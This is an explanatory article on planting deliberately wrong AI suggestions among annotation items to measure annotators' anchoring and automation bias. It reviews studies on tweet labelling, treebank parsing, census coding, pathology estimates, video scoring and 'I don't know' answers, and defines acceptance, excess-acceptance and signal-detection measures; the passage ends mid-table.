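# Using deliberately wrong machine suggestions to measure how far annotators are anchored

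## What a deliberately wrong suggestion can measure

Annotators label data that researchers analyse or use to train and test computer models. They might mark which tweets support a policy or score a chatbot's answers. In many projects, a model now suggests a label, score or marking first, and the annotator accepts or changes it. These suggestions, also called pre-annotations, save time, but the annotator has to catch the model's mistakes. To measure how well annotators do this, a project manager can include some deliberately wrong suggestions and count how often annotators leave the wrong answer in place.

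*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes an ordinary annotation project, with no planted errors. Social science students sorted German tweets from the start of the pandemic into four classes: unrelated to government measures, commenting on them neutrally, supporting them or refuting them. Some of the students saw labels suggested by a language model, which the researchers had trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. One tweet reported that the fashion model Naomi Campbell had worn a protective suit on a trip, and the language model suggested "Comment". The tweet mentions no government measure, so the right label is "Unrelated", and a student had to notice this and overrule the suggestion.

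Scores raise the same difficulty. Suppose a rater is comparing two chatbot answers to a question about a painkiller dose, and the screen shows another model's scores, 8 out of 10 for answer A and 5 for answer B. Answer A reads better but recommends twice the safe dose. The rater might well have looked up the dose if she had seen no scores, but the scores give her some reason to think it has already been checked.

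Nobody can call a suggestion wrong without knowing the right answer. A gold label is an answer that the organisers have established as correct before the test, independently of the machine's suggestion. Some gold labels are more certain than others. Anyone can look up the dose of a painkiller, but when four researchers each labelled all 200 tweets, they all chose the same label for only a little over half. For about a quarter, fewer than three agreed, and the group had to settle on an answer afterwards.

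Anchoring is the shift of a judgement towards a displayed suggestion. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 for numerical estimates. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Suppose the screen suggests an 8 for answer A, which gives a wrong dose. A rater who looks up the dose and marks the answer down, but gives it a 6 where she would otherwise have given a 3, shows anchoring. If she doesn't look up the dose because of the suggested 8, she shows automation bias, and her score will probably end up near 8. The two overlap, and it is often impossible to tell from the final score alone which one occurred.

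What one can count is the result. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that the screen attributed to "the AI". The researchers had in fact prepared the values by hand, some right and some wrong. They define two rates:

- Undercorrection is the number of wrong suggestions that the annotator marks as correct, divided by the number of wrong suggestions shown.
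- Overcorrection is the number of correct suggestions that the annotator marks as wrong, divided by the number of correct suggestions shown.

Describing an annotator takes both the undercorrection rate and the rate at which they reject correct suggestions, because someone who rejects everything has an undercorrection rate of zero but is useless as an annotator. Workers with a more negative attitude to AI showed a milder version of this pattern, leaving fewer wrong values uncorrected but also rejecting more of the correct ones.

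### Why agreement with the machine is weak evidence

Most projects have a much cheaper number to hand, which is how often annotators accept the suggestion. Suppose the model is right on 92% of items and an annotator accepts 92% of its suggestions. The match looks reassuring. But write *u* for the undercorrection rate and *o* for the overcorrection rate, and the share of suggestions that the annotator accepts is

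0.92 × (1 − *o*) + 0.08 × *u*.

This equals 0.92 whenever 0.92 × *o* = 0.08 × *u*, and very different annotators satisfy that condition. Here are three, each with 10,000 items, of which 9,200 have a right suggestion and 800 have a wrong one.

| Annotator | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions changed | Share accepted overall | Wrong labels at the end | Accepted out of 100 planted errors |
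|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every item and never slips | 0 | 0 | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| Catches half of the errors, and spoils some good labels | 400 | 400 | 92% | 800 | 50 |
| Changes 8% of items at random, without reading | 736 | 736 | 92% | at least 1,472 | 92 |

The middle row assumes that the annotator correctly relabels each error they catch. The acceptance figure is the same for everyone, but the careless annotator leaves the data nearly twice as bad as the machine's raw output, and the one who catches half of the errors leaves it exactly as bad as the raw output. Perhaps nobody behaves quite like the bottom row, though a bored worker who changes an item now and then to look diligent would come close.

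A seeded error is a suggestion that the organisers know is wrong and show on purpose. Each showing of a seeded error to one annotator is a probe. The acceptance rate is the share of probes on which the annotator gives the seeded wrong answer. It doesn't depend on how good the model is, because the organisers know in advance that all of these suggestions are wrong.

An annotator who accepts every suggestion has an acceptance rate of 100%, which would make a manager suspicious if they knew the model was right 92% of the time. But if the manager calculated the model's accuracy by comparing its suggestions with the annotators' finished labels, an annotator who accepts everything would make the model appear perfect.

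The tweet study shows how hard it is to tell from ordinary annotation records whether annotators check suggestions. Beck and colleagues reasoned that students who came to trust the model would accept more and more of its labels. They concluded that annotators remain critical, because the acceptance rate in the group whose model stayed fixed was 73% in one round and 72% in the next. But the rate could be just as steady if students consistently failed to check. The study also included 60 control tweets with gold labels, which were little help because they came from the same 200 tweets used to build the model. The model's suggestions were right on 97% of the controls, which left only about two wrong ones. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97%, while the group scored 91%.

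In the group whose model kept updating, one student accepted almost every suggested label and spent less than a second on each item. The researchers noticed because everyone else had needed at least seven seconds, and they discarded the student's work. Accepting every suggestion in that group would have scored about 94% on the control tweets, while the group averaged 83%. Students in the study also changed 99 suggestions of "Comment" to "Unrelated", which is evidence that they were reading, but that count doesn't show how many wrong suggestions they left in place.

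Agreement among annotators has a similar weakness. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.78 for students who saw suggestions from the fixed model and 0.48 for students who saw none. Some of that gain may be real improvement. But people who accept the same wrong label also agree with each other, so *Bias in the Loop* warns that agreement may overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same pre-annotations.

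### How correcting a parser raised its score

In linguistics, correcting a program's output became the normal way to build a corpus. In 1993 the makers of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences with grammatical labels, reported that annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's tags. They took the higher agreement as a point in favour of correcting. Projects for German, French and Arabic also had annotators correct a program's output. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested whether these annotators were drifting toward the program's answers.

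The researchers used two pairs of programs. Each pair consisted of a tagger, which assigns parts of speech, and a parser, which identifies the word that each word depends on and the relation between them (subject, object and so on). The two parsers, Turbo and RBG, were about equally good on standard tests but made different mistakes. The students annotated 360 sentences (6,979 tokens) from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned roles to five trained students. One annotated the sentence from scratch and another reviewed that work to produce a human version. A third reviewed and corrected the output of the Turbo pair, and a fourth did the same for the RBG pair. The fifth later acted as judge. The researchers did not tell the reviewers whether the labels came from a program or a person.

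Each sentence now had three finished versions, and the researchers scored both parsers against all three. The table gives the percentage of words for which the parser found both the right head word and the right relation.

| Parser | Scored against the human version | Against the version corrected from its own output | Against the version corrected from the other parser's output |
|---|---|---|---|
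| Turbo | 82.29 | 89.16 | 84.42 |
| RBG | 82.05 | 87.87 | 84.86 |

The two parsers score equally well against the human version. Turbo scores 4.3 points higher than RBG on a test set made by correcting Turbo's output, and RBG scores about 3.5 points higher than Turbo on one made by correcting RBG's. Turbo's measured error falls from 17.7% on the human version to 10.8% on the version made from its own output, and the measured error for part-of-speech tags roughly halves. Each parser also scores two to three points higher on the version made from the other's output than on the human version, presumably because the two parsers tend to produce some of the same analyses.

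The correctors may simply have been right, with the parser catching things that a student starting from scratch had missed. To test this, judges ranked the differing versions without knowing their source. On the relation labels, they preferred the human version to the Turbo-based one in 61.5% of disagreements and to the RBG-based one in 57.7%. So correcting a parser made the labels worse on average, though the parser-based answer won many disputes. When a corrector had approved a relation that only one of the two parsers had produced, judges preferred the human label around 80% of the time, compared with 51.6% when both parsers had produced it. Some of the gain that the parsers shared was therefore probably deserved, and most of the damage came from correctors missing mistakes that only one parser had made.

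The students had trained for two months and then worked on a similar corpus for five. Their form had a # sign on every line, which they had to delete or follow with a correction, so they could not approve a line by overlooking it. Berzak and colleagues expected this experience to weaken anchoring, so beginners might be anchored more strongly. One weakness is that the human version also came from a student who reviewed someone else's labels, and it may lean toward the first annotator in the same way.

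### Planting the errors

Showing this took three versions of every sentence and a judge, which few projects could manage for their whole output. Even then, the researchers did not know beforehand which of the parsers' labels were wrong. Seeding uses errors that the organisers already know about.

Statistical offices had met the same difficulty decades earlier with people in the machine's place. A census coder turns a written answer, such as a person's line of work, into a code number, and a verifier then checks the code. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports that verifiers who could see the first coder's number tended to leave wrong codes alone. The office's rule of thumb was that half of them survived. In one sample from the Swedish census of 1965, checking removed 53% of the errors in an easy variable, a person's relationship to the head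 of the household, and only 34% of the errors in the industry code. (Lyberg measured this against the majority view of three expert coders, and he allows that the method probably makes the verifiers look somewhat worse than they were.)

As a remedy, from the 1970 data year the US National Center for Health Statistics had two more coders code the causes of death in a tenth of each batch without seeing the original codes (Harris and French, 1980, *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*). The equivalent for pre-annotation is to have people label items without seeing a suggestion, which gives up the time that the suggestions were meant to save. This makes sense for a sample but is hard to justify for every item.

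Survey coding offices also used master sets, which are collections of items whose correct codes are already known. Lyberg describes using them to train coders and to see whether a coder's work deteriorates during production. Putting wrong codes on some of those items and passing them to a verifier along with the rest makes a seeded-error test. Software engineers arrived at a similar test by inserting known faults into a program to see what share of them the testers find, which also lets them estimate how many real faults remain. Crowdsourcing platforms made it routine to mix test questions with known answers into paid work. A seeded error goes further than an ordinary test question by checking whether a worker who can do the task still does it when a plausible wrong answer is already there.

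In a hypothetical project, a company has 100,000 new items to label, and its model suggests a label for each. The model is wrong on 8,000 of them (8%), but nobody knows which ones. The company also has 5,000 other items with gold labels. It gives each of these a wrong suggestion and mixes them in with the rest, so annotators work through 105,000 items that all look alike. If the annotators check properly, they will give the right answer for nearly all of the 5,000. The overall acceptance rate could not show whether they had checked properly.

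A test of this kind goes in the following order.

1. Choose the measure, and decide which annotators will label the same items with no suggestion on the screen. Without that comparison there is no way to tell anchoring from plain difficulty.
2. Collect the gold items and write a wrong suggestion for each.
3. Set the number of seeded errors, their share of all items, and the order in which they appear.
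4. Decide what to tell the annotators about the suggestions and about the test.
5. Run it, keep a record of every suggestion and every answer, and take the seeded wrong answers out of the finished data.
6. Work out from the acceptance rate how many of the model's own errors probably got through, and how much trust that estimate deserves.

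## Choosing the measure and the comparison group

The first result of a seeded-error test is the acceptance rate, *A*. Imagine a test in which annotators give the seeded wrong label on 350 of 1,000 probes, so that *A* = 350 ÷ 1,000 = 35%. Some of those mistakes have nothing to do with the suggestion. The items may be hard, or the wrong label may be one that people often pick by themselves. To find out how common the mistake is anyway, the organisers ask other annotators to label the same items with no suggestion on the screen. This unaided group gives the same wrong label 12% of the time. Call that rate *U*. Excess acceptance is the difference:

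*E* = *A* − *U* = 35% − 12% = 23 percentage points.

*U* has to count the seeded wrong label and no other. The answers in the example might break down like this.

| | Seeded wrong label | Another wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion shown | 12% | 18% | 70% |
| Wrong suggestion shown | 35% | 10% | 55% |

The unaided group makes mistakes on 30% of the items. Subtracting all 30 points from the 35% acceptance rate would give 5 points and hide most of the effect, because 18 of the 30 are wrong labels other than the seeded one. Accuracy falls by 15 points, which is less than the excess acceptance, because some annotators who accepted the seeded label would otherwise have chosen a different wrong one.

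The acceptance rate measures how much error enters the finished labels. A company deciding whether its labels are good enough to train a model on needs this number, because a wrong label does the same harm whether or not the annotator would have chosen it without the suggestion. Excess acceptance measures how much of the error the suggestion caused, so it matters more when the company is deciding whether to keep showing suggestions. Two items can both have an acceptance rate of 35% while the unaided group gets one wrong 2% of the time and the other 34% of the time. Hiding the suggestions would remove nearly all the error on the first item but almost none on the second, where the labelling instructions probably need work.

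One unaided group can be the baseline for several comparisons. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), some annotators tagged quotes without suggestions. Others saw a language model's tags as text, as text with a note that they came from an AI, or as labels already highlighted in the form. If seeded errors replaced the model's own tags, subtracting the same *U* from each aided group's acceptance rate would give an excess for each way of displaying a suggestion.

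### The share of annotators that the suggestion moved

The excess of 23 points is a share of all annotators, including the 12% who would have given the wrong label on their own. The suggestion had no chance to change their answer. Leaving them out gives

*E* ÷ (1 − *U*) = 23 ÷ 88 = 26%.

So about a quarter of the annotators who would not have made this mistake alone made it because of the suggestion. Economists who study advertising and political campaigns use the same calculation and call the result a persuasion rate. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) defines it as the share of people who take an action because of a message, among those who would not have taken it without the message.

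Unlike the subtraction, the step from 23 points to 26% assumes that a wrong suggestion never deters anyone from giving the wrong label. If this holds, 12% of annotators would give the wrong label either way, 23% give it only when they see it suggested, and 65% never give it. The sizes of these groups follow from the two rates, but nobody can observe which group a particular annotator belongs to, because the same person can't label the same item for the first time both with and without the suggestion.

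The assumption could easily fail. An annotator in a hurry might choose "Comment" for an unrelated tweet, yet stop and reread the tweet when a machine proposes "Comment". Some people also distrust machine labels on principle. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who disliked AI changed more of its suggestions, both right and wrong. Suppose the suggestion scares off 3 of the 12 points of annotators who would have chosen the wrong label unaided. Then 26 points, not 23, chose it only because they saw it, and the share moved is 26 ÷ 88, or 30%. At the extreme, the suggestion scares off all 12, every one of the 35 acceptances is new, and the share is 35 ÷ 88, or 40%. So 26% is a lower bound, and the true share could be as high as 40%. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) makes the same point about campaigns, where the formula is exact if nobody reacts against the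 message and a lower bound otherwise.

A related figure divides by the acceptances. If no annotator avoids a wrong label because it was suggested, 23 of the 35 points, or 66%, are wrong labels chosen only because they were suggested. A project manager who finds 350 wrong labels can expect roughly 230 of those items to lose that particular wrong label if the team labels them again from scratch. These percentages all describe the same test, so a report that gives one should always state its denominator.

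### Why the good suggestions count too

As before, *u* is the undercorrection rate, the share of wrong suggestions left in place, and *o* is the overcorrection rate, the share of correct suggestions changed. On the seeded errors, *u* normally equals the acceptance rate. To measure *o*, the organisers need a second set of gold-labelled items on which they show correct suggestions.

Signal detection theory separates an annotator's ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones from their general readiness to accept suggestions. It assumes that each suggestion looks more or less right to the annotator, who accepts those above some threshold. Right suggestions look better on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so an annotator who can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones has a *d′*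 of 0. The response criterion, written *c*, describes where the annotator puts the threshold. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to people taking advice from AI, and uses a negative *c* for a leaning towards accepting and a positive *c* for a leaning towards rejecting.

Both come from the two error rates. Write *z*(*p*) for the point on the standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

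*d′* = *z*(1 − *o*) − *z*(*u*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(1 − *o*) + *z*(*u*)]

Take two invented annotators, Ines and Tomas, who each see 100 wrong suggestions and 100 right ones.

| | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions changed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 16 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Tomas | 50 | 2 | 2.1 | −1.0 |

Ines and Tomas are about equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but Tomas accepts suggestions more often when he is unsure. The acceptance rate alone therefore makes Ines look three times as careful as Tomas.

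Whether he should depends on how accurate the machine is. If the model is right on 920 of 1,000 items, Ines changes about 147 correct labels to wrong ones and accepts 13 wrong ones, which leaves 160 wrong labels. Tomas changes 18 and accepts 40, which leaves 58 (assuming both find the right label whenever they change a wrong one). Tomas therefore delivers much better data, despite his worse acceptance rate. If the model is right only half the time, Ines still leaves 160 wrong labels, but Tomas leaves 260. The calculation in *Beyond AI advice* leads to the same conclusion: accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

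An annotator with low sensitivity (a *d′* near zero) needs training or better information on the screen, while one with a lenient threshold, like Tomas, might only need to hear that the model's accuracy has dropped.

An annotator who accepts none of 20 seeded errors has a *u* of 0, and *z*(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which turns 0 out of 20 into 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people can tell AI teammates from human ones. The version of the theory given here assumes that the impressions of right and wrong suggestions vary equally around their averages, and one pair of error rates isn't enough to test this.

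Interpreting an overcorrection rate requires an unaided comparison group, just as interpreting an acceptance rate does. If an annotator changes 16% of the correct suggestions, but unaided annotators get 30% of the same items wrong, the suggestions have prevented about half of the mistakes.

### Randomising the suggestions across items

The comparison judgments, made without machine suggestions, can come from different people or from the same person judging twice, and this choice affects which other factors influence the measured anchoring effect.

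A randomised design shows each annotator each item once, with a wrong suggestion, a right one or none, chosen at random. Hard items then appear about equally often in all three conditions, so a difference between the conditions comes from the suggestions. A model's natural errors are harder to interpret because models often fail on items that people also find hard. A high acceptance rate on those items could reflect either the influence of the suggestion or the difficulty of the item. Showing the same tweet with a right label to one annotator and a wrong label to another keeps the item's difficulty the same in both conditions.

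The lottery can assign items, so that every annotator gets some with suggestions and some without, or it can assign annotators, so that some never see a suggestion. In the first design, the unaided answers come from people who have just been checking suggestions. Several bad suggestions in a row might make them more careful on the items with an empty form, or they might have got used to having a starting point and do worse without one. Either effect would make *U* differ somewhat from the rate at which people go wrong when they work alone. The second design avoids this problem, but the groups contain different people, and the unaided group has a slower and duller job. If more of its members give up, and the careless ones give up first, those who remain will make fewer errors than the original group would have, so *U* will be too low and excess acceptance will look too large.

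Randomising also gives the organisers only group rates, so they know that the wrong label became 23 points more common but can't tell which answers changed.

### Asking the same person twice

In the other design, the annotator first judges the item alone and then judges it again with the suggestion. Each person is their own comparison, so the design needs fewer people, which matters when they are pathologists. It also shows every change as it happens. For scores and other numbers, this allows a measure called the weight of advice:

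weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. For scores, this is more useful than an acceptance rate, which would count only the pathologists who gave exactly 40% and miss those who moved only part of the way.

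In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this design with 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, waited two weeks, and then estimated again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the patches had a ten-second countdown. The advice reduced the average distance from the true percentage from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

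The researchers also looked for cases in which the advice did harm. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. The experts made 560 estimates with the AI, and in 67 of them an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with it. The change corrected the expert's estimate in 29 cases, and in the other 38 the expert had been right without the AI and changed to a wrong estimate. The researchers divided 38 by 560 and reported an automation bias rate of 7%.

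The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong to begin with. Bad advice could not have turned any of those from right to wrong. The natural denominator for an acceptance rate is the number of cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. If there were 190 such cases, the experts switched to a wrong estimate in 20% of them; if there were 95, they did so in 40%. Comparing the 7% with the 35% in the invented test would make the pathologists look far more resistant to bad advice than anyone has shown them to be.

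The researchers used the AI's own errors instead of inventing them because they wanted to see how experts respond to realistic ones. They had trained the AI on breast cancer images from one collection and then applied it to images from that collection and others. It was highly accurate on about half of the patches and often wrong on the rest. However, the researchers didn't control which patches carried a wrong figure, and patches the AI gets wrong may be difficult for people too.

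For the pull of the advice on all estimates, good and bad, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the final estimate is a weighted mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate.

The model also includes a constant and an adjustment for each expert. By this estimate, the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. The weight on the AI was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. It was 0.74 when the AI's figure was closer to the truth than the expert's had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts therefore seem to have used some judgement about which advice to follow, but bad advice still influenced them.

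It is hard to tell how much of this pull came from seeing the advice, because nobody made the second estimate without it. First estimates are partly luck, so if the experts had simply looked again, many of their worst guesses would have moved towards the truth, and therefore towards an AI that is right more often than not. A model fitted to those answers would have given some weight to AI figures that the experts had never seen. The countdown might add to this, since it made the first estimates less accurate too. A second look can also shift an estimate from 26% to 24%, which is enough to cross the line. Some of the 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones may have been of this kind. A group that estimates twice without advice would show how many.

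When organisers calculate the weight of advice case by case, it is undefined if the advice equals the first answer, and it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the pathologist who first said 20% sees the AI's 40% and goes down to 10%, her weight is −0.5. Rosbach and colleagues also used a version that always stays between 0 and 1, which averaged 0.51. But it measures the size of each change and ignores its direction, so the pathologist who moved away from the advice would score 0.25, the same as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards it.

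Whether annotators answer before or after seeing the suggestion also matters. An annotator who has already written down an answer has a position to defend, whereas an annotator in a pre-annotation project sees the machine's label before forming a view. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared the two orders in radiology by showing some readers the AI results from the start and others only after a provisional decision. The readers who decided first found the AI less useful, though they took no longer. A test in which annotators judge alone first may therefore understate the anchoring in a project where the suggestion comes first.

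### Recognising a wrong score and being moved by it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) combined the same two-round design with seeded errors. The EduPanel program uses a Google language model to score teaching videos for a particular kind of student, rating each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. The researchers had it score 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, for 120 scores in total. Twelve experts with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, then scored all 12 videos without seeing the program's scores.

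In the second round, each expert saw the program's score and its reasons, rated their agreement with the score from 1 to 5, and could change their own score. The researchers had replaced 34 of the 120 program scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points. They later excluded 8 of these because the videos did not clearly show that the score was wrong. That left 26 valid seeded errors, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh. For comparison, they used the 80 unaltered scores that were within one point of the right answer.

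Twelve experts rated 26 seeded errors and 80 good scores, giving 312 and 960 ratings respectively. The results look quite different when each percentage is shown with its denominator. Counts calculated from the rounded percentages are approximate.

| Outcome | Reported | Out of | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert disagrees with a seeded score (agreement of 1 or 2) | 44% | 312 ratings | 137 |
| Expert disagrees with a good score | 10% | 960 ratings | 96 |
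| Expert changes own score after seeing a seeded score | 21% | 312 ratings | 66 |
| Expert changes own score after seeing a good score | 17% | 960 ratings | 163 |
| Change goes towards the seeded score and away from the right one | 17% | 66 changes | 11 |
| Expert adopts a good suggestion | 16% | 960 ratings | 154 |

The experts caught fewer than half of the seeded errors. They caught larger errors more often, flagging 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also noticed excessive praise more often (51%) than excessive criticism (40%). The researchers report an AUC of 0.77, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rating of a seeded score shows less agreement than a randomly chosen rating of a good score, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC uses the whole agreement scale, so it doesn't depend on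 the decision to count only a 1 or a 2 as a catch.

Signal detection formulas give nearly the same result. With an undercorrection rate of 56% and an overcorrection rate of 10%, *d′* is about 1.1 and *c* is about −0.7. From that *d′*, the theory predicts an AUC of 0.79. So the experts could tell bad scores from good ones moderately well, but they tended to let scores pass.

Annotators can leave a wrong score unchallenged without following it, though. The experts left about 175 seeded errors unchallenged, but they moved towards a seeded score and away from the right one in only about 11 of 312 ratings, or 3.5%. The reported misdirection rate of 17% is a share of the changes alone, while the 16% rate of adopting good suggestions is a share of all ratings, so the two can't be compared directly. When both are measured as shares of all ratings, the experts followed good scores between four and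 five times as often as they were misled by seeded ones.

Seeded errors can do more damage in pre-annotation than they did in this study. Each expert in the study already had their own score on record, and an expert who did nothing kept it. In pre-annotation, the machine's label is already in the form, so an inattentive annotator leaves the error in the data. Organisers who want to know what will end up in the data should therefore count the final answers, in a form that works like the real one. A question about agreement is still worth adding on some items, since it can show whether people missed the error or saw it and left it.

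The study's right answers are also less reliable than a gold label should be. One researcher decided them after reading the experts' blind scores, their discussion and the program's comments, and the experts had often disagreed (their agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect). When the researchers derived the answers in four other ways, using only the blind scores, the AUC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 and the misdirection rate between 14% and 17%. The experts' scores on the untouched items became more accurate in the second round, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody rescored the videos without the program's help, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

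### Giving annotators a way to say "I don't know"

All the measures so far assume that an annotator gives some answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people could also decline to answer, and much of the effect was on whether they did. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They picked these questions because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. In each experiment, a randomly chosen group of participants had no access to the AI.

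In Study 1a, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it about each question. Study 1b repeated the experiment with prepared AI answers, and the rates were 44% and 3%. Study 4 came closest to pre-annotation, because the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not participants wanted it. Half of the participants in that study also earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the shares of right, wrong and declined answers. The researchers report the right and declined shares, and the wrong share is the remainder.

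| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 14% | 79% | 7% |

With no money at stake, the AI's answers raised the share of wrong answers by about 53 percentage points. Around 20 of those points correspond to lost right answers, and the other 33 to people who would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know. If the form had forced people to guess when they didn't know, and a quarter of the unaided group's guesses had been right, that group would have been wrong 64% of the time and the measured harm would have been about 28 points. A test without an "I don't know" option would therefore have missed roughly half of the damage. This matters in an annotation project because an item marked as unclear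 can go to a colleague, whereas a confident wrong label goes straight into the data.

Confidence also rose. In Study 2, which measured it on a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 30 without the AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake. A project that sends low-confidence labels for review would have missed most of these errors.

Money helped a little. In Study 4 it doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's answer, from 7% to 14%, but it did nothing for people without the AI. When people could choose whether to consult the AI, they also asked less often with money at stake, about 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's readiness to decline, but none of the three experiments that tested this found it. Money made people slightly more likely to decline, by similar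 amounts with and without the AI. Still, people who saw the AI's answer with money at stake declined far less often than people who had neither the AI nor money at stake. The stake was only ten cents, so larger stakes might have more effect.

These numbers can't be turned into excess acceptance, because the researchers counted whether an answer was right but not whether it matched the wrong answer on the screen. Two of the 18 prepared answers were also acceptable under the answer key. One said that the turtle is green, and the key accepts "green". The other said that the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wears white with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white". Participants who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored about 11% on average. Participants who saw the AI's answers with no money at stake scored between 7% and 11% in the last three experiments, which is about what copying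 would produce.

The questions were also extreme. Annotators usually see suggestions that are right most of the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually good. They might stop even more often, since they would have more reason to trust the advice.

A seeded-error test should offer an "I don't know" or "unclear" option to both the unaided group and the annotators who see suggestions, and choosing it should be as quick as accepting a suggestion. Probes answered "I don't know" stay in the denominator of the acceptance rate, because the annotator saw the wrong suggestion and did not adopt it. The organisers should also report the share of these answers in each group. Leaving "I don't know" answers out can also distort *d′*. If the suggestions persuade unsure annotators to commit to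 a label, the aided group's calculation will include difficult judgments that the unaided group could skip.

Other questions on the form can affect how often people decline to answer. In Study 2, people with no AI and no money at stake declined 17% of the time, compared with 36% in Study 1a and 44% in Study 1b. The researchers suspected that asking for a confidence rating after every question had encouraged guessing. When they dropped the rating in Study 3, the refusal rate rose to 32%. Organisers who want both measures could ask for confidence on a separate set of items.

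## Writing the wrong suggestions

The result of a seeded-error test depends heavily on which errors the organisers plant. In the emissions study *Bias in the Loop*, online workers accepted 18% of the wrong values that contained a mistyped digit and 69% of those that broke a definition rule. An organiser could make the same workers look careful or careless by choosing one kind of error or the other. The two kinds differ in plausibility, meaning how hard it is to tell a wrong suggestion from a right one with the information the annotator has. Planted errors should be as plausible as the ones the project's own model makes, as far as those are known.

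### From a gold item to a usable error

Wrong suggestions should go on items whose gold label nobody seriously disputes. If the organisers planted "Comment" on a tweet that had divided the four researchers in the tweet project, an annotator who left it in place might agree with one of them rather than being anchored. Using only the unanimous tweets avoids this, but they are easier than average, so annotators will probably catch more errors on them than on the rest of the data.

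How the gold labels were produced also matters. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation that includes the emissions experiment, describes a gold standard for emission values in which language model annotations and non-expert reviewers replaced much of the domain experts' work. This saves money, but a reviewer who approves a machine's proposal may already have been swayed by it. For the few hundred items in a seeded test, an organiser can probably afford to have an expert label each one from scratch.

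Once each item has a wrong answer, experts who had no part in writing it should check it on the same screen that the annotators will use. They should see right and wrong suggestions mixed together and unlabeled, because a reviewer who knows that every suggestion is wrong will find a reason to reject each one. For each suggestion, the expert says whether it is right and points to the evidence. For example, the chatbot answer that recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller has to be dropped if the safe dose isn't on the screen and annotators aren't allowed to look it up, because a careful annotator would then be no more likely than a careless one to catch the error.

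Screening the errors after the test wastes the work annotators did on the discarded ones. Dong and colleagues had to throw out 8 of their 34 altered scores. At that rate, an organiser who needs 100 usable errors would have to write about 130.

The last step is a pilot with a few annotators who will not take part in the real test, some working with suggestions and some without. It shows which errors everybody catches, which nobody catches, and which items people get wrong even without suggestions. Errors that the pilot group missed should go back to the experts and stay in if the experts still find them sound, because deleting all of them would automatically lower the acceptance rate.

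If a language model stands in for the pilot group, its opinion of which errors are hard for people needs checking against people. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with 19 students who judged whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. When the models saw only the answer and gave a verdict straight away, they agreed with the students hardly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.065). Letting them reason first raised the kappa to 0.48, which is moderate agreement at best.

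### Four sources of wrong answers

Organisers can collect errors the model really made, alter gold labels by rule, use the labels that unaided annotators confuse, or ask a language model to write errors.

| Source | Realism | Cost | Control over type and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
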